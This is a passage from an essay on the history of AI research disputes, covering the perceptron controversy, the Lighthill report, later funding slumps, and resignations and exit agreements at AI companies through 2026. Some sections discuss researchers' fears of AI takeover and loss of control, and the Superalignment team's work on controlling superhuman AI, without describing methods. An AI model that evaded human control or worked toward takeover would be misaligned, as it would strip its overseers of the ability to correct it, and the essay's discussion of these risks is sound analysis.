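Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic AI. But he also concluded that computers would never think, because nobody would be able to write down the rules by which people think. Neural networks avoided this obstacle by learning from examples. In *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) revisited the four areas where Dreyfus had seen stagnation: games, translation, pattern recognition and problem solving. He judged that neural networks now outperform humans in all of them except problem solving, and the mathematical results of 2026 have mostly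 removed that exception. These networks run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had thought were the wrong kind of machine.

### Did one book end the work on neural networks?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described early AI as a rivalry between researchers who programmed computers to manipulate symbols and researchers who simulated neurons. The symbolic researchers modeled intelligence on problem solving, while their rivals modeled it on learning. While Hubert Dreyfus was attacking symbolic AI from outside the field, the neural network researchers were running out of money and ideas.

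Their best-known machine was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University developed in the late 1950s. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training consists of adjusting the weights. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are on. But no choice of weights will make it fire when exactly one input is on, a function called exclusive-or. To fire for either input alone, both weights, w₁ and w₂, must be greater than the threshold θ. To stay silent when both inputs are off, θ must be at least zero. It follows that

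w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ

so the perceptron also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong. An extra layer of units solves the problem, but at the time nobody had a reliable way to train more than one layer.

In the popular version, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* proved that perceptrons had limits of this kind, and research on neural networks stopped until the 1980s. Minsky encouraged this version himself, telling an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those".

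For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that neural network research had run into trouble years before Minsky and Papert's analysis. A 1961 review article had already used exclusive-or to explain what single-layer networks couldn't do. In 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen unsolved problems, some of which Minsky and Papert later analysed. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks with two adjustable layers, but failed and moved on to antennas and signal processing in the mid-1960s. A group at the Stanford Research Institute also gave up neural networks and switched to symbolic AI.

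Rosenblatt was already short of money before the book came out. Marvin Denicoff, who funded research at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, whereas the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could spend millions. ARPA had chosen to fund symbolic AI. Growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965, and the Pentagon's budget for 1970 restricted its research to work relevant to the military. Another naval official, Marshall Yovits, doubted that Rosenblatt could have done much with a larger grant, because the hardware he needed didn't exist. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

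Neural network research was therefore already struggling when *Perceptrons* was published, though the book probably made recovery harder. Its proofs were about single-layer networks, and Minsky and Papert's pessimism about networks with more layers was only an "intuitive judgement". Rosenblatt's colleague David Block pointed this out in a review in 1970, but most people still took the book as a verdict on the whole approach. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, whose proponents by then had their own funding and authority and could use the book to justify their position. Papert came close to agreeing in *One AI or Many?*, where he retold the affair as Snow White, with himself and Minsky as the huntsmen and the Pentagon's research money as the motive. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on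 neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, recalled "political hostility" from both Minsky and Papert.

Olazaran belongs to a school of sociology which holds that a theory's technical superiority results from winning a controversy, and so can't explain why it won. His own interviews support a more modest role for social pressure. Widrow stopped because he couldn't get the method to work, which is a technical reason. Social pressure better explains why the view that nobody could yet train these networks turned into the view that nobody should try.

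A few researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, mostly outside the main centres of AI. Many worked in Europe or Japan, and they often presented their work as neuroscience or psychology. Interest revived in the mid-1980s, when back-propagation, a method of training several layers of a network at once, became widely known.

### The second lean period

Geoffrey Hinton started graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, near the low point for neural network research. "People thought I was just completely crazy", he says in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*. In the same article, Yann LeCun recalls that Hinton wrote one paper in coded language to get around the taboo on neural networks. Both men were speaking decades later, after their approach had succeeded, and may have embellished their accounts.

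There is evidence from the time for the slump that began in the late 1990s. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 paper by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, reports that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Titles that mentioned support vector machines, a rival method then in fashion, were more likely to succeed. Simard and colleagues described a neural network that misread 0.4 per cent of the 10,000 handwritten digits in a standard test, the best result they knew of. The best support vector machine in their comparison misread 0.6 per cent.

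The NIPS correlation comes closer to the comparison test than anything in the Dreyfus affair, but it doesn't account for the quality of the papers. After a decade of popularity, the neural network papers of 2000 may have been duller than the others. Yoshua Bengio's memories suggest prejudice. According to Deep Dojo's *Firsthand history of deep learning*, he had to pressure his students to work on neural networks because they were afraid that reviewers would reject their papers, and some reviewers did so merely because the topic was out of date. LeCun puts more weight on reviewers' ignorance. In KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015), he says that a computer vision conference rejected a paper in 2011 because the reviewers didn't know convolutional networks, the type he had developed for images. Simard and colleagues offer a third explanation, that people thought training a network required "arcane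 black magic". Engineers who thought so could avoid neural networks without having any opinion about their future.

The minority survived partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded it when almost nobody else would. From 2004, the institute gave Hinton's circle about $10 million over ten years. The group also started calling its subject "deep learning", which sounded fresher. In 2012, Hinton and two students won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs, by a wide margin, and most of the field soon accepted their approach.

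It is less clear how much time the field lost. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* notes that the winning network depended on the huge ImageNet collection of pictures and on software that let researchers use graphics chips for work other than graphics, neither of which existed in 1995. Hinton himself credits larger datasets and faster processors with turning neural networks from a curiosity into a practical method. Some of the doubt was therefore a fair judgement of what networks could do on the computers of the day, but it was a mistake to assume that those limits would last.

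Being right about neural networks didn't make the three men early believers in AGI. When they won the Turing Award, Bengio said human-level AI might take a very long time, and LeCun said the smartest systems had less common sense than a house cat. LeCun's record on neural networks is a good reason to take his technical ideas seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that he can predict when AGI will arrive.

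### The Lighthill report

In Britain a sceptic prevailed, and the enthusiasts lost their funding. In 1971 Brian Flowers, the head of the Science Research Council, which funded most scientific research at British universities, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research. Lighthill was famous for his work on fluids and claimed no previous acquaintance with AI, according to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. The council said it chose an outsider to get an unbiased view, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). But in *What is science for?* (2020), Agar used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered him at the start. Agar also argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems.

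Lighthill worked for 39 days, for a fee of £491.40, and listed about fifty people he had drawn on, including Minsky and John McCarthy. He divided the field into advanced automation (category A), the use of computers to study the brain (category C), and the robotics and general-purpose research that was supposed to connect them (category B). He saw a future for automation and brain research, as long as each stayed close to its parent discipline, but very little for the bridge between them. McCarthy objected that if anyone took this scheme seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". Donald Michie, the leading figure in AI at Edinburgh, had divided the field in almost the same way in 1964, with his own subject next to the bridge.

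After the report came out in 1973, British funding for AI fell, especially for robotics. Funding recovered about ten years later, when the government responded to a large Japanese computing project with the Alvey programme. Michie lost more than most researchers. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill wrote with evident satisfaction that his report had allowed Edinburgh to reorganise its AI work "while Michie moved to the sidelines".

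Michie did get a hearing, since the council printed his rebuttal in the same volume as the report. Eleven researchers from American institutions also wrote to Flowers to protest. It is also unclear whether Michie suffered for his faith in AI. His colleagues quarrelled so badly that the university considered moving one research group to another department, and other departments resented the AI researchers' publicity and light teaching. According to the overview in the *Lighthill 1973 Report*, Edinburgh had also been pressing for an American computer. A funding council might have wanted to intervene for these reasons, whatever it thought of AI.

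Lighthill's best technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion. In tasks such as proving theorems, the number of possibilities a program must search grows so quickly that a faster computer hardly helps. This was a real obstacle for the methods of 1973. He was also sensibly cautious about SHRDLU, a program that could hold a conversation about toy blocks. He praised it but remarked that one swallow doesn't make a summer, and researchers failed to extend its approach to the rest of the world. His dismissal of general-purpose AI looks mistaken now, since the most capable systems today are general-purpose. He never accepted that he had been wrong about anything important, and in 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

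Lighthill was also not hostile to neural networks. Olazaran observes that the report gave them as much attention as symbolic AI, at a time when American funders had little interest in them.

### When AI researchers avoided the future

Disappointments like these also affected what researchers were willing to say. The main scientific society for AI published a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). According to its chapter on ethics and safety, led by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, the field went through several "winters" because it had promised too much, and other computer scientists often regarded it with suspicion. Before deep learning took off, even many people who worked on machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and emphasised the statistical rigour of their work. AI researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers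 such as Nick Bostrom did so instead.

Alan Turing said in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but academics later avoided the idea. In the 1970s Weizenbaum became a heretic at MIT for warning about the dangers of his colleagues' work, though he worried more about their view of human beings than about machines seizing power. The AAAI panel writes that later arguments about loss of control clashed with academics' "general aversion to futuristic speculation". Researchers who studied immediate harms, such as unfair discrimination, found somewhat more support.

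This is weaker evidence of exclusion than the earlier cases. The chapter doesn't identify anyone who lost a job or a grant for talking about AGI. Russell also has a stake in the question, because he has warned for years that people could lose control of AI, but the panel included well-known sceptics such as Rodney Brooks and Subbarao Kambhampati, and its members commented on one another's chapters. The chapter mostly describes self-censorship, which leaves few records such as rejection letters.

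The taboo on speculation applied in principle to everyone, including a professor who predicted that AGI was two centuries away. But when experts say nothing about a subject, they seem to doubt it. Their silence also left AGI to philosophers and futurists, which probably made it look even less respectable to scientists.

People who wanted to build AGI could still seek funding elsewhere. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with AGI as its goal, and Google bought the company in 2014. Academics remained reluctant for longer. The AAAI panel says this changed in recent years, when a good number of leading academics signed public statements such as the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

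Researchers who expected rapid progress now look better informed than colleagues who avoided the topic. As an example, the panel said that five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a system with instructions in plain English, such as "answer as Gandhi might". Nobody yet knows whether those who feared a loss of control were right.

### Which outsiders people remember

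The unpopular opinion in these cases changed from decade to decade. At MIT in the 1960s, it was risky to doubt that machines would soon think. Papert wrote polemics against both Dreyfus, who thought the whole project was misguided, and Rosenblatt's followers, who only wanted to pursue it differently. By 2000, it was embarrassing to suggest that machines might soon think. Any bias in the field's forecasts probably changed direction as well. Forecasts of human-level AI based only on the views of respectable AI researchers would have been too early in 1965 and perhaps too late in 2005.

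Cases like Hinton's are poor evidence that outsiders are usually right. People tell stories about Hinton because he won, and hardly anyone writes about a researcher whom the field ignored and who was wrong. Suppose that only 10 per cent of excluded researchers were right, and that historians are nine times as likely to write about one who was right as about one who was wrong. By the formula for heard share, half of the excluded researchers in the history books will have been right.

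Besides perceptrons, Rosenblatt worked in the 1960s on memory transfer, the idea that an untrained rat could acquire memories from the brain of a trained one. The Office of Naval Research continued to support his small projects on memory but declined to pay for a large perceptron. Memory transfer came to nothing, and few people remember it. The navy would seem to have failed to recognize talent if judged only by its decision on the perceptron, and to have been too generous if judged only by its support for the memory work.

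Denicoff had seen many more failures than historians have. He told Olazaran that researchers had often assured him they needed just one more year, or one more million dollars. Some may have been right, but a funder can't tell which ones by how convinced they are.

Some of the researchers who were right are remembered far better than others. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, Schmidhuber complains that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton cite one another heavily and neglect pioneers who worked on deep networks half a century earlier, such as the Ukrainian Alexey Ivakhnenko. He isn't neutral either, because he has his own claims to priority.

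Advice from dissenters who succeeded has the same bias. Hinton tells young scientists to follow their intuitions, arguing that good intuitions deserve to be followed and that people with bad ones will fail whatever they do. This is easier for him to say because he has won a Turing Award. His argument also overlooks the possibility that someone with bad intuitions could do useful work by listening to colleagues.

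The verdicts also depend on when they are made. Neural networks looked like a failure in 1970, a success in 1990, a failure again in 2000 and a triumph after 2012. Dreyfus's claim of victory in 2007 was reasonable then but would have been much harder to defend ten years later.

These cases show that AI researchers have sometimes shunned people, and kept money or publication from them, for reasons other than the quality of their work. To find out how often such people are right, someone would have to choose a sample before knowing who was right. A good start would be to compare the papers NIPS rejected in 2000, if the records survive, with accepted papers of similar quality. Most of the rejected authors have probably never been interviewed.

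## Disputes and departures at AI companies and institutes since 2020

Disputes since 2020 are much better documented than the conference rejections of 2000. Leaked emails, exit contracts and resignation letters record what researchers and managers told each other, often on the day they said it. The researchers disagree about nearly everything to do with AGI. Timnit Gebru opposes pursuing it, LeCun thinks language models will never reach it, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon left their employers because they thought it was coming soon and could be catastrophic.

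### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. That autumn they wrote a paper with Emily Bender and others, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about whether language models could be too big. It warned about the energy used in training, datasets too large for anyone to check for bias, and readers who mistake fluent sentences for understanding. A "stochastic parrot" strings likely words together without grasping their meaning. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because it already used language models in its search engine.

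A manager approved the paper, and the group submitted it to a conference. In November a vice-president told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru asked who had objected and exactly what they had said, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not tell her. She also sent a long complaint about management to an internal mailing list. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. According to Time, Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

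Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email published by the newsletter Platformer. He wrote that the group had submitted the paper for review one day before the deadline instead of two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. These reasons are less convincing because Google does not seem to have held everyone to the same standard. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. This is only one person's experience, but most stories of this kind include no comparison with a colleague.

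After Gebru left, Mitchell used a script to search her own work email for evidence of how Google had treated her colleague. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had co-written the paper, but many employers would dismiss someone for copying files, regardless of their views on language models.

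The paper's contents clearly led to Google's demand. It is harder to say whether they also led to Gebru losing her job, since by the time Google acted she had set conditions and criticised her managers to a large group of colleagues. The dispute was not about when AGI would arrive. A company that blocks papers on its products' flaws may make those products look safer or more capable than they are, but this affects forecasts of AGI only indirectly.

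Gebru told the Associated Press that she knew large technology companies would blacklist her, and she founded an independent institute instead. But in the Associated Press' *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), she says she doubts the paper would have drawn much attention if Google hadn't fired her. She still has a public platform, and in 2026 she described AI research as "corporate-driven and sloppy" in Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru*.

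### Two critics of existential-risk research

A year after Gebru's exit, two researchers complained of similar pressure from people who fear AI. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both of which studied threats to human survival. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated this research. They used the term for a set of views that places enormous value on a technologically advanced future and judges present dangers by whether they threaten it. They thought these views were unrepresentative of humanity and wanted more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take.

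Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for the movement that supplied much of the field's money, that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. She said some senior scholars had told them that the field welcomed criticism and then tried to stop them publishing. According to Cremer, these scholars mostly feared offending funders such as Open Philanthropy, a large foundation.

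Some readers replied that the reviewers might simply have thought the paper was weak. They said it grouped together people who disagreed with one another, and that advising against publishing a bad argument is part of a colleague's job. Others were sympathetic, and in 2022 members of the movement ran a contest that offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of it. The contest was some evidence of openness, though it also let the people being criticised choose which criticism to reward.

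Cremer didn't name the scholars, so nobody can check what they said or why. She also didn't report that any funder had refused her a grant because of the paper. She and Kemp said they did not know whether the fears about money were justified. But such fears can affect a field even when they are mistaken. If researchers keep quiet because they wrongly believe a foundation punishes critics, the foundation never gets a chance to show them otherwise. Its records wouldn't reveal the problem either, because these researchers don't send in applications for it to reject.

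The paper was not suppressed. Cremer and Kemp published it online, and the story about the pressure brought it more readers. Like Gebru's paper, it is weak evidence of how researchers are treated because of their AGI timelines. Someone who thinks AGI is five years away can still agree with Cremer and Kemp that a small group of philosophers and donors shouldn't decide what to do about it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

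The best evidence of pressure at OpenAI is a contract for departing employees. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company required them to agree never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned.

Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He said he expected to lose equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

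After Piper's article, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity, though the signature doesn't prove that he had read them closely. OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from the promise and let Kokotajlo keep his stake.

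The agreement applied to everyone, whatever they thought of AGI, so it fails the simplest form of the comparison test. But it burdened critics more. A departing engineer who admired OpenAI gave up nothing by promising not to criticise it, while someone who thought the company was endangering the public had to give up either a fortune or the freedom to say so. The secrecy made this worse, because outsiders who didn't know about the contract couldn't take it into account when former employees stayed silent. A journalist who interviewed twenty of them and heard no criticism might have concluded that the company had done nothing wrong.

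In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and with regulators, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was important and already had an anonymous hotline.

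Other complaints at OpenAI were about resources. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, led its Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). *The New Yorker* later reported that the team had received 1 or 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, although the company had publicly pledged a fifth, according to a summary by Tech Brew. The shortfall doesn't show why OpenAI withheld the computing power, and a company short of chips might break a promise to any team whose work brings in no money. But Altman told the magazine that his "vibes" don't match much traditional AI safety work, which suggests that disagreement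 played some part.

Kokotajlo complained to Fortune (2024) that people who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI felt a "chilling effect" and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, also resigned, and the company disbanded his team. Obsolete's *End of an Era* describes him as one of the last of OpenAI's safety old guard.

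By late 2025 OpenAI's economists were making a similar complaint. In December *Wired* reported that Tom Cunningham, who had studied the economic effects of AI, had left after telling colleagues that the team was drifting from research into advocacy for the company. People close to the team said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about economic harm, such as lost jobs. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, as the leading company in AI, also had to build solutions. A spokesman said the team did rigorous work and had expanded. A model has to be fairly capable before it can put many people out of work, so findings of widespread job losses would not support scepticism about AGI. If OpenAI did hold such findings back, it made AI's effects look milder but did not make AGI look closer.

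### LeCun leaves Meta

LeCun joined Meta, then called Facebook, in 2013 and founded its main AI research laboratory. In June 2025 the company hired Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of the data firm Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal, and put him in charge of its AI efforts. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, began reporting to Wang. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some in the laboratory LeCun had founded, but spared the new group building its most advanced language models. On 19 November LeCun told colleagues in a memo that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company.

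He was blunter in a later interview with the *Financial Times*. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he described Wang as inexperienced in research and Meta's new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled". He said that staying had become "politically difficult", and that he was sure many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him not to tell the world that language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

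In that remark, LeCun described what he believed his colleagues wanted. He didn't say that anyone had ordered him to keep quiet. He had been saying much the same in public since at least early 2023, when he called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI, and Meta kept employing him for nearly three more years. Since his opinion hadn't changed, it can't by itself explain when he left. In the meantime, Meta had invested heavily in the technology he disparaged and put someone else in charge of that work.

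Wang told staff that the October cuts would mean fewer conversations before each decision, a reason based on size rather than doctrine. Meta said little about why LeCun left, but Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reported that Meta planned to become a partner in his new company. In his memo, LeCun thanked Zuckerberg for supporting his research. Companies don't usually offer partnerships to people they are trying to silence, although a friendly announcement also suits both sides when someone famous leaves.

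Meta also sidelined people on the other side of the argument, who built language models. LeCun says that Zuckerberg lost confidence in the staff behind Llama 4, a language model released in April 2025, after it emerged that they had tested different versions on different benchmarks to get better scores. He says Zuckerberg then pushed aside the whole organisation responsible. Meta's leaders seem to have been willing to demote anybody who wasn't helping them catch up with OpenAI and Google, and LeCun's ideas promised results only after several years.

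LeCun's view therefore contributed to his exit, mainly by making his work less useful to Meta's new strategy. That fits the definition of marginalisation only if an equally distinguished researcher who believed in language models would have kept his independence under Wang, and nobody knows whether that would have happened. LeCun says he would have resented taking orders on any subject.

### The resignations of 2026

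Jacob Coxon was far less well known. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports his claim that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before about 2030.

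According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. He did not accuse them of faking their safety work. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast a competitor, but he expected that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had seen little evidence either way.

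*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a routine statement about the strength of its safeguards and that OpenAI declined to comment. Individual employees were franker. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. He considered the danger from current models low. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "We need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

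Hubinger, who runs a team at Anthropic, holds much the same view of the danger as Coxon and has publicly given a numerical estimate of it, so the company evidently does not push people out for fearing extinction. Coxon dissented on the narrower question of whether people with that fear should keep building the technology. He had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei's plan for "pacing" development did not involve halting it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was unimpressed by that plan and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

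Coxon says in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express more fear in private. If so, a poll of public statements would understate how worried the companies' leaders are. Bender and the AI Now Institute suspect the opposite, that companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. Private conversations are hard to verify, but at least one senior researcher, Hubinger, confirmed the fear under his own name in his reply.

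David Robinson left OpenAI about a month later. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that the company's culture was broken. His main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that OpenAI finds problems by releasing products and then improves its guardrails, which "guarantees periodic failures". He thought the failures get bigger as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to take the kind of care that nuclear plants do. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

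Nobody seems to have forced Robinson out, and as a writer of OpenAI's safety reports, he was not obviously denied a hearing. He complained that neither the reports nor the people who wrote them could slow the launches down. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny, which summarises TechCrunch's article on his resignation, notes that the article did not report any link with those dismissals. Without the evidence against the three, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would have dismissed anyone who did the same thing.

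### How departures change the mix of views

Each departure removes one opinion from a company, and a steady run of them can change what its staff as a whole believe. Suppose a company keeps its size constant and replaces everyone who leaves. A share p of its recruits hold some view. Each year a fraction a of the people with that view leave, and a fraction b of everyone else. Since people who leave at a rate of a stay for 1/a years on average, the view's share of the staff eventually settles at

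share = kp / (kp + 1 − p), where k = b / a

The formula for heard share also applies here, with length of stay in place of attention. If 20 per cent of recruits are seriously worried about catastrophe, and 30 per cent of the worried leave each year compared with 10 per cent of the others, k is one third. If the worried start as 20 per cent of the staff, they fall to 13 per cent after three years and eventually to 7.7 per cent. This happens without anyone changing their mind or any manager discriminating in hiring.

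Hard figures on departures are scarce. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people to work on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. The company was growing quickly at the time, so the group's share of the staff fell faster than its size. He suspected that most of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, though he couldn't speak for all of them.

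In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the members most likely to complain effectively. The 2024 departures from OpenAI look like an example. Sutskever had been on the board, Leike ran a team, and Brundage advised the leadership, so together they had more influence than 14 ordinary employees.

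However, people who leave often stay in the industry. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, and Leike joined them in 2024. Such moves lower the share of worried researchers at one company and raise it at another, without changing the share across both. They matter for forecasts when an audience hears mostly from one company. A reporter who asks OpenAI's staff about extinction may hear less concern than they would have in 2020, and take that as reassurance.

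LeCun's exit affected the balance of opinion on timelines rather than risk, since the staff who remain after a company loses its best-known sceptic will on average expect AGI sooner. Losing people like Kokotajlo leaves a staff who are on average less afraid of AGI. A company that loses both kinds could end up with a staff who expect AGI soon and expect it to go well, even if few of the people it hired held both views.

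Many employees who worry about AI's dangers have stayed at their companies, so resignations are an incomplete measure of concern. According to an interview carried by The Bhutanese, Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues before he left and found that they broadly agreed about the danger. They stayed out of a kind of fatalism, thinking that the race would go on without them and that they might as well make their own work as safe as possible. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

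In October 2026 Bengio (2026) published an open letter in the newsletter Transformer, addressed to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He told those who truly put safety first that it was time to quit the frontier companies. He granted that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also admitted that he had spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue his own research.

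The argument for staying is that someone worried about the risks needs to be present when decisions are made. If 20 per cent of a company's employees were worried and half of them resigned, their share would drop to 11 per cent, and the decisions would be left to people who were less worried. Christiano, who puts the risk of an AI takeover higher than most, has chosen to sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Whether it is better to stay or leave depends on whether such people can stop a launch, and Robinson's experience suggests that writing the safety report isn't enough. Bengio has an interest in the answer, because his letter invites readers to join organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. Such organisations also give researchers who leave another place to work.

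### Why leaving can bring a bigger audience

Coxon was little known on 7 September, but his post drew more than 115 million views within about a day of his resignation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with earlier exits. Leike's 2024 post got 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his letter got about 1 million in two days. Seniority can't explain why Coxon's post drew more attention than Leike's, because Leike had run a safety team, while Coxon was junior to him and did not work on safety.

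Part of the explanation applies to anyone who quits. Journalists are more likely to report a researcher's resignation than a warning she has repeated every month for three years. She can usually speak more freely after leaving, unless a contract like OpenAI's prevents it. Giving up a good job is also evidence of sincerity, because people rarely do it for an opinion they don't hold. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Sincerity is not evidence of accuracy, since many people have given up more than he did for beliefs that turned out to be false.

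Other causes were specific to September 2026. Lichtenberg points to public anger about data centres, which had grown into majority opposition earlier that year. Coxon may also have planned well. According to paddo, *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post. His colleagues also agreed with him in public, which had not happened to Leike or Sharma on nearly the same scale.

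Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep coming across it, so they repeat it and expose more people to it. This works equally well for true and false claims. Coxon mostly made the same argument as Sharma and reached an audience over a hundred times larger, though his evidence was not proportionately stronger.

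Hubinger and two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account. Their endorsements add some evidence, but less than they seem to, because all four worked at the same company, had seen much the same models and had presumably talked to one another. If the errors in their risk estimates had a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier example, four such people would provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. They are much better witnesses to what people at Anthropic believe, which was the part of Coxon's claim they were best placed to confirm.

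A researcher can have too little influence in one place and a great deal in another. Gebru lost her say over Google's models, but her paper gained readers. Kokotajlo went from an internal team at OpenAI to leading *AI 2027*, one of the most widely discussed forecasts of AGI. The same view may have a k well below 1 inside a company and far above 1 in the newspapers.

Judging opinion inside AI companies from resignation letters would also make staff seem far more alarmed than they are, even if every letter were honest, because employees' views affect whether they leave and explain why. An employee who decides that AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to do both. One who thinks the danger is exaggerated will probably stay and keep receiving shares, and one who merely thinks AGI is thirty years away can go on improving a useful product. Fame also affects who is heard. LeCun could announce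 his doubts when he left because he was already well known, whereas the *Financial Times* would not interview an unknown engineer who left because language models bored her.

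## Who receives money and jobs

Counts of jobs, grants and computing power also cover the people who stayed, unlike resignation letters. Since 2020 several teams have made such counts, mostly to measure how far a few companies have come to dominate AI, but none recorded what researchers thought about AGI.

### Companies' share of people and computers

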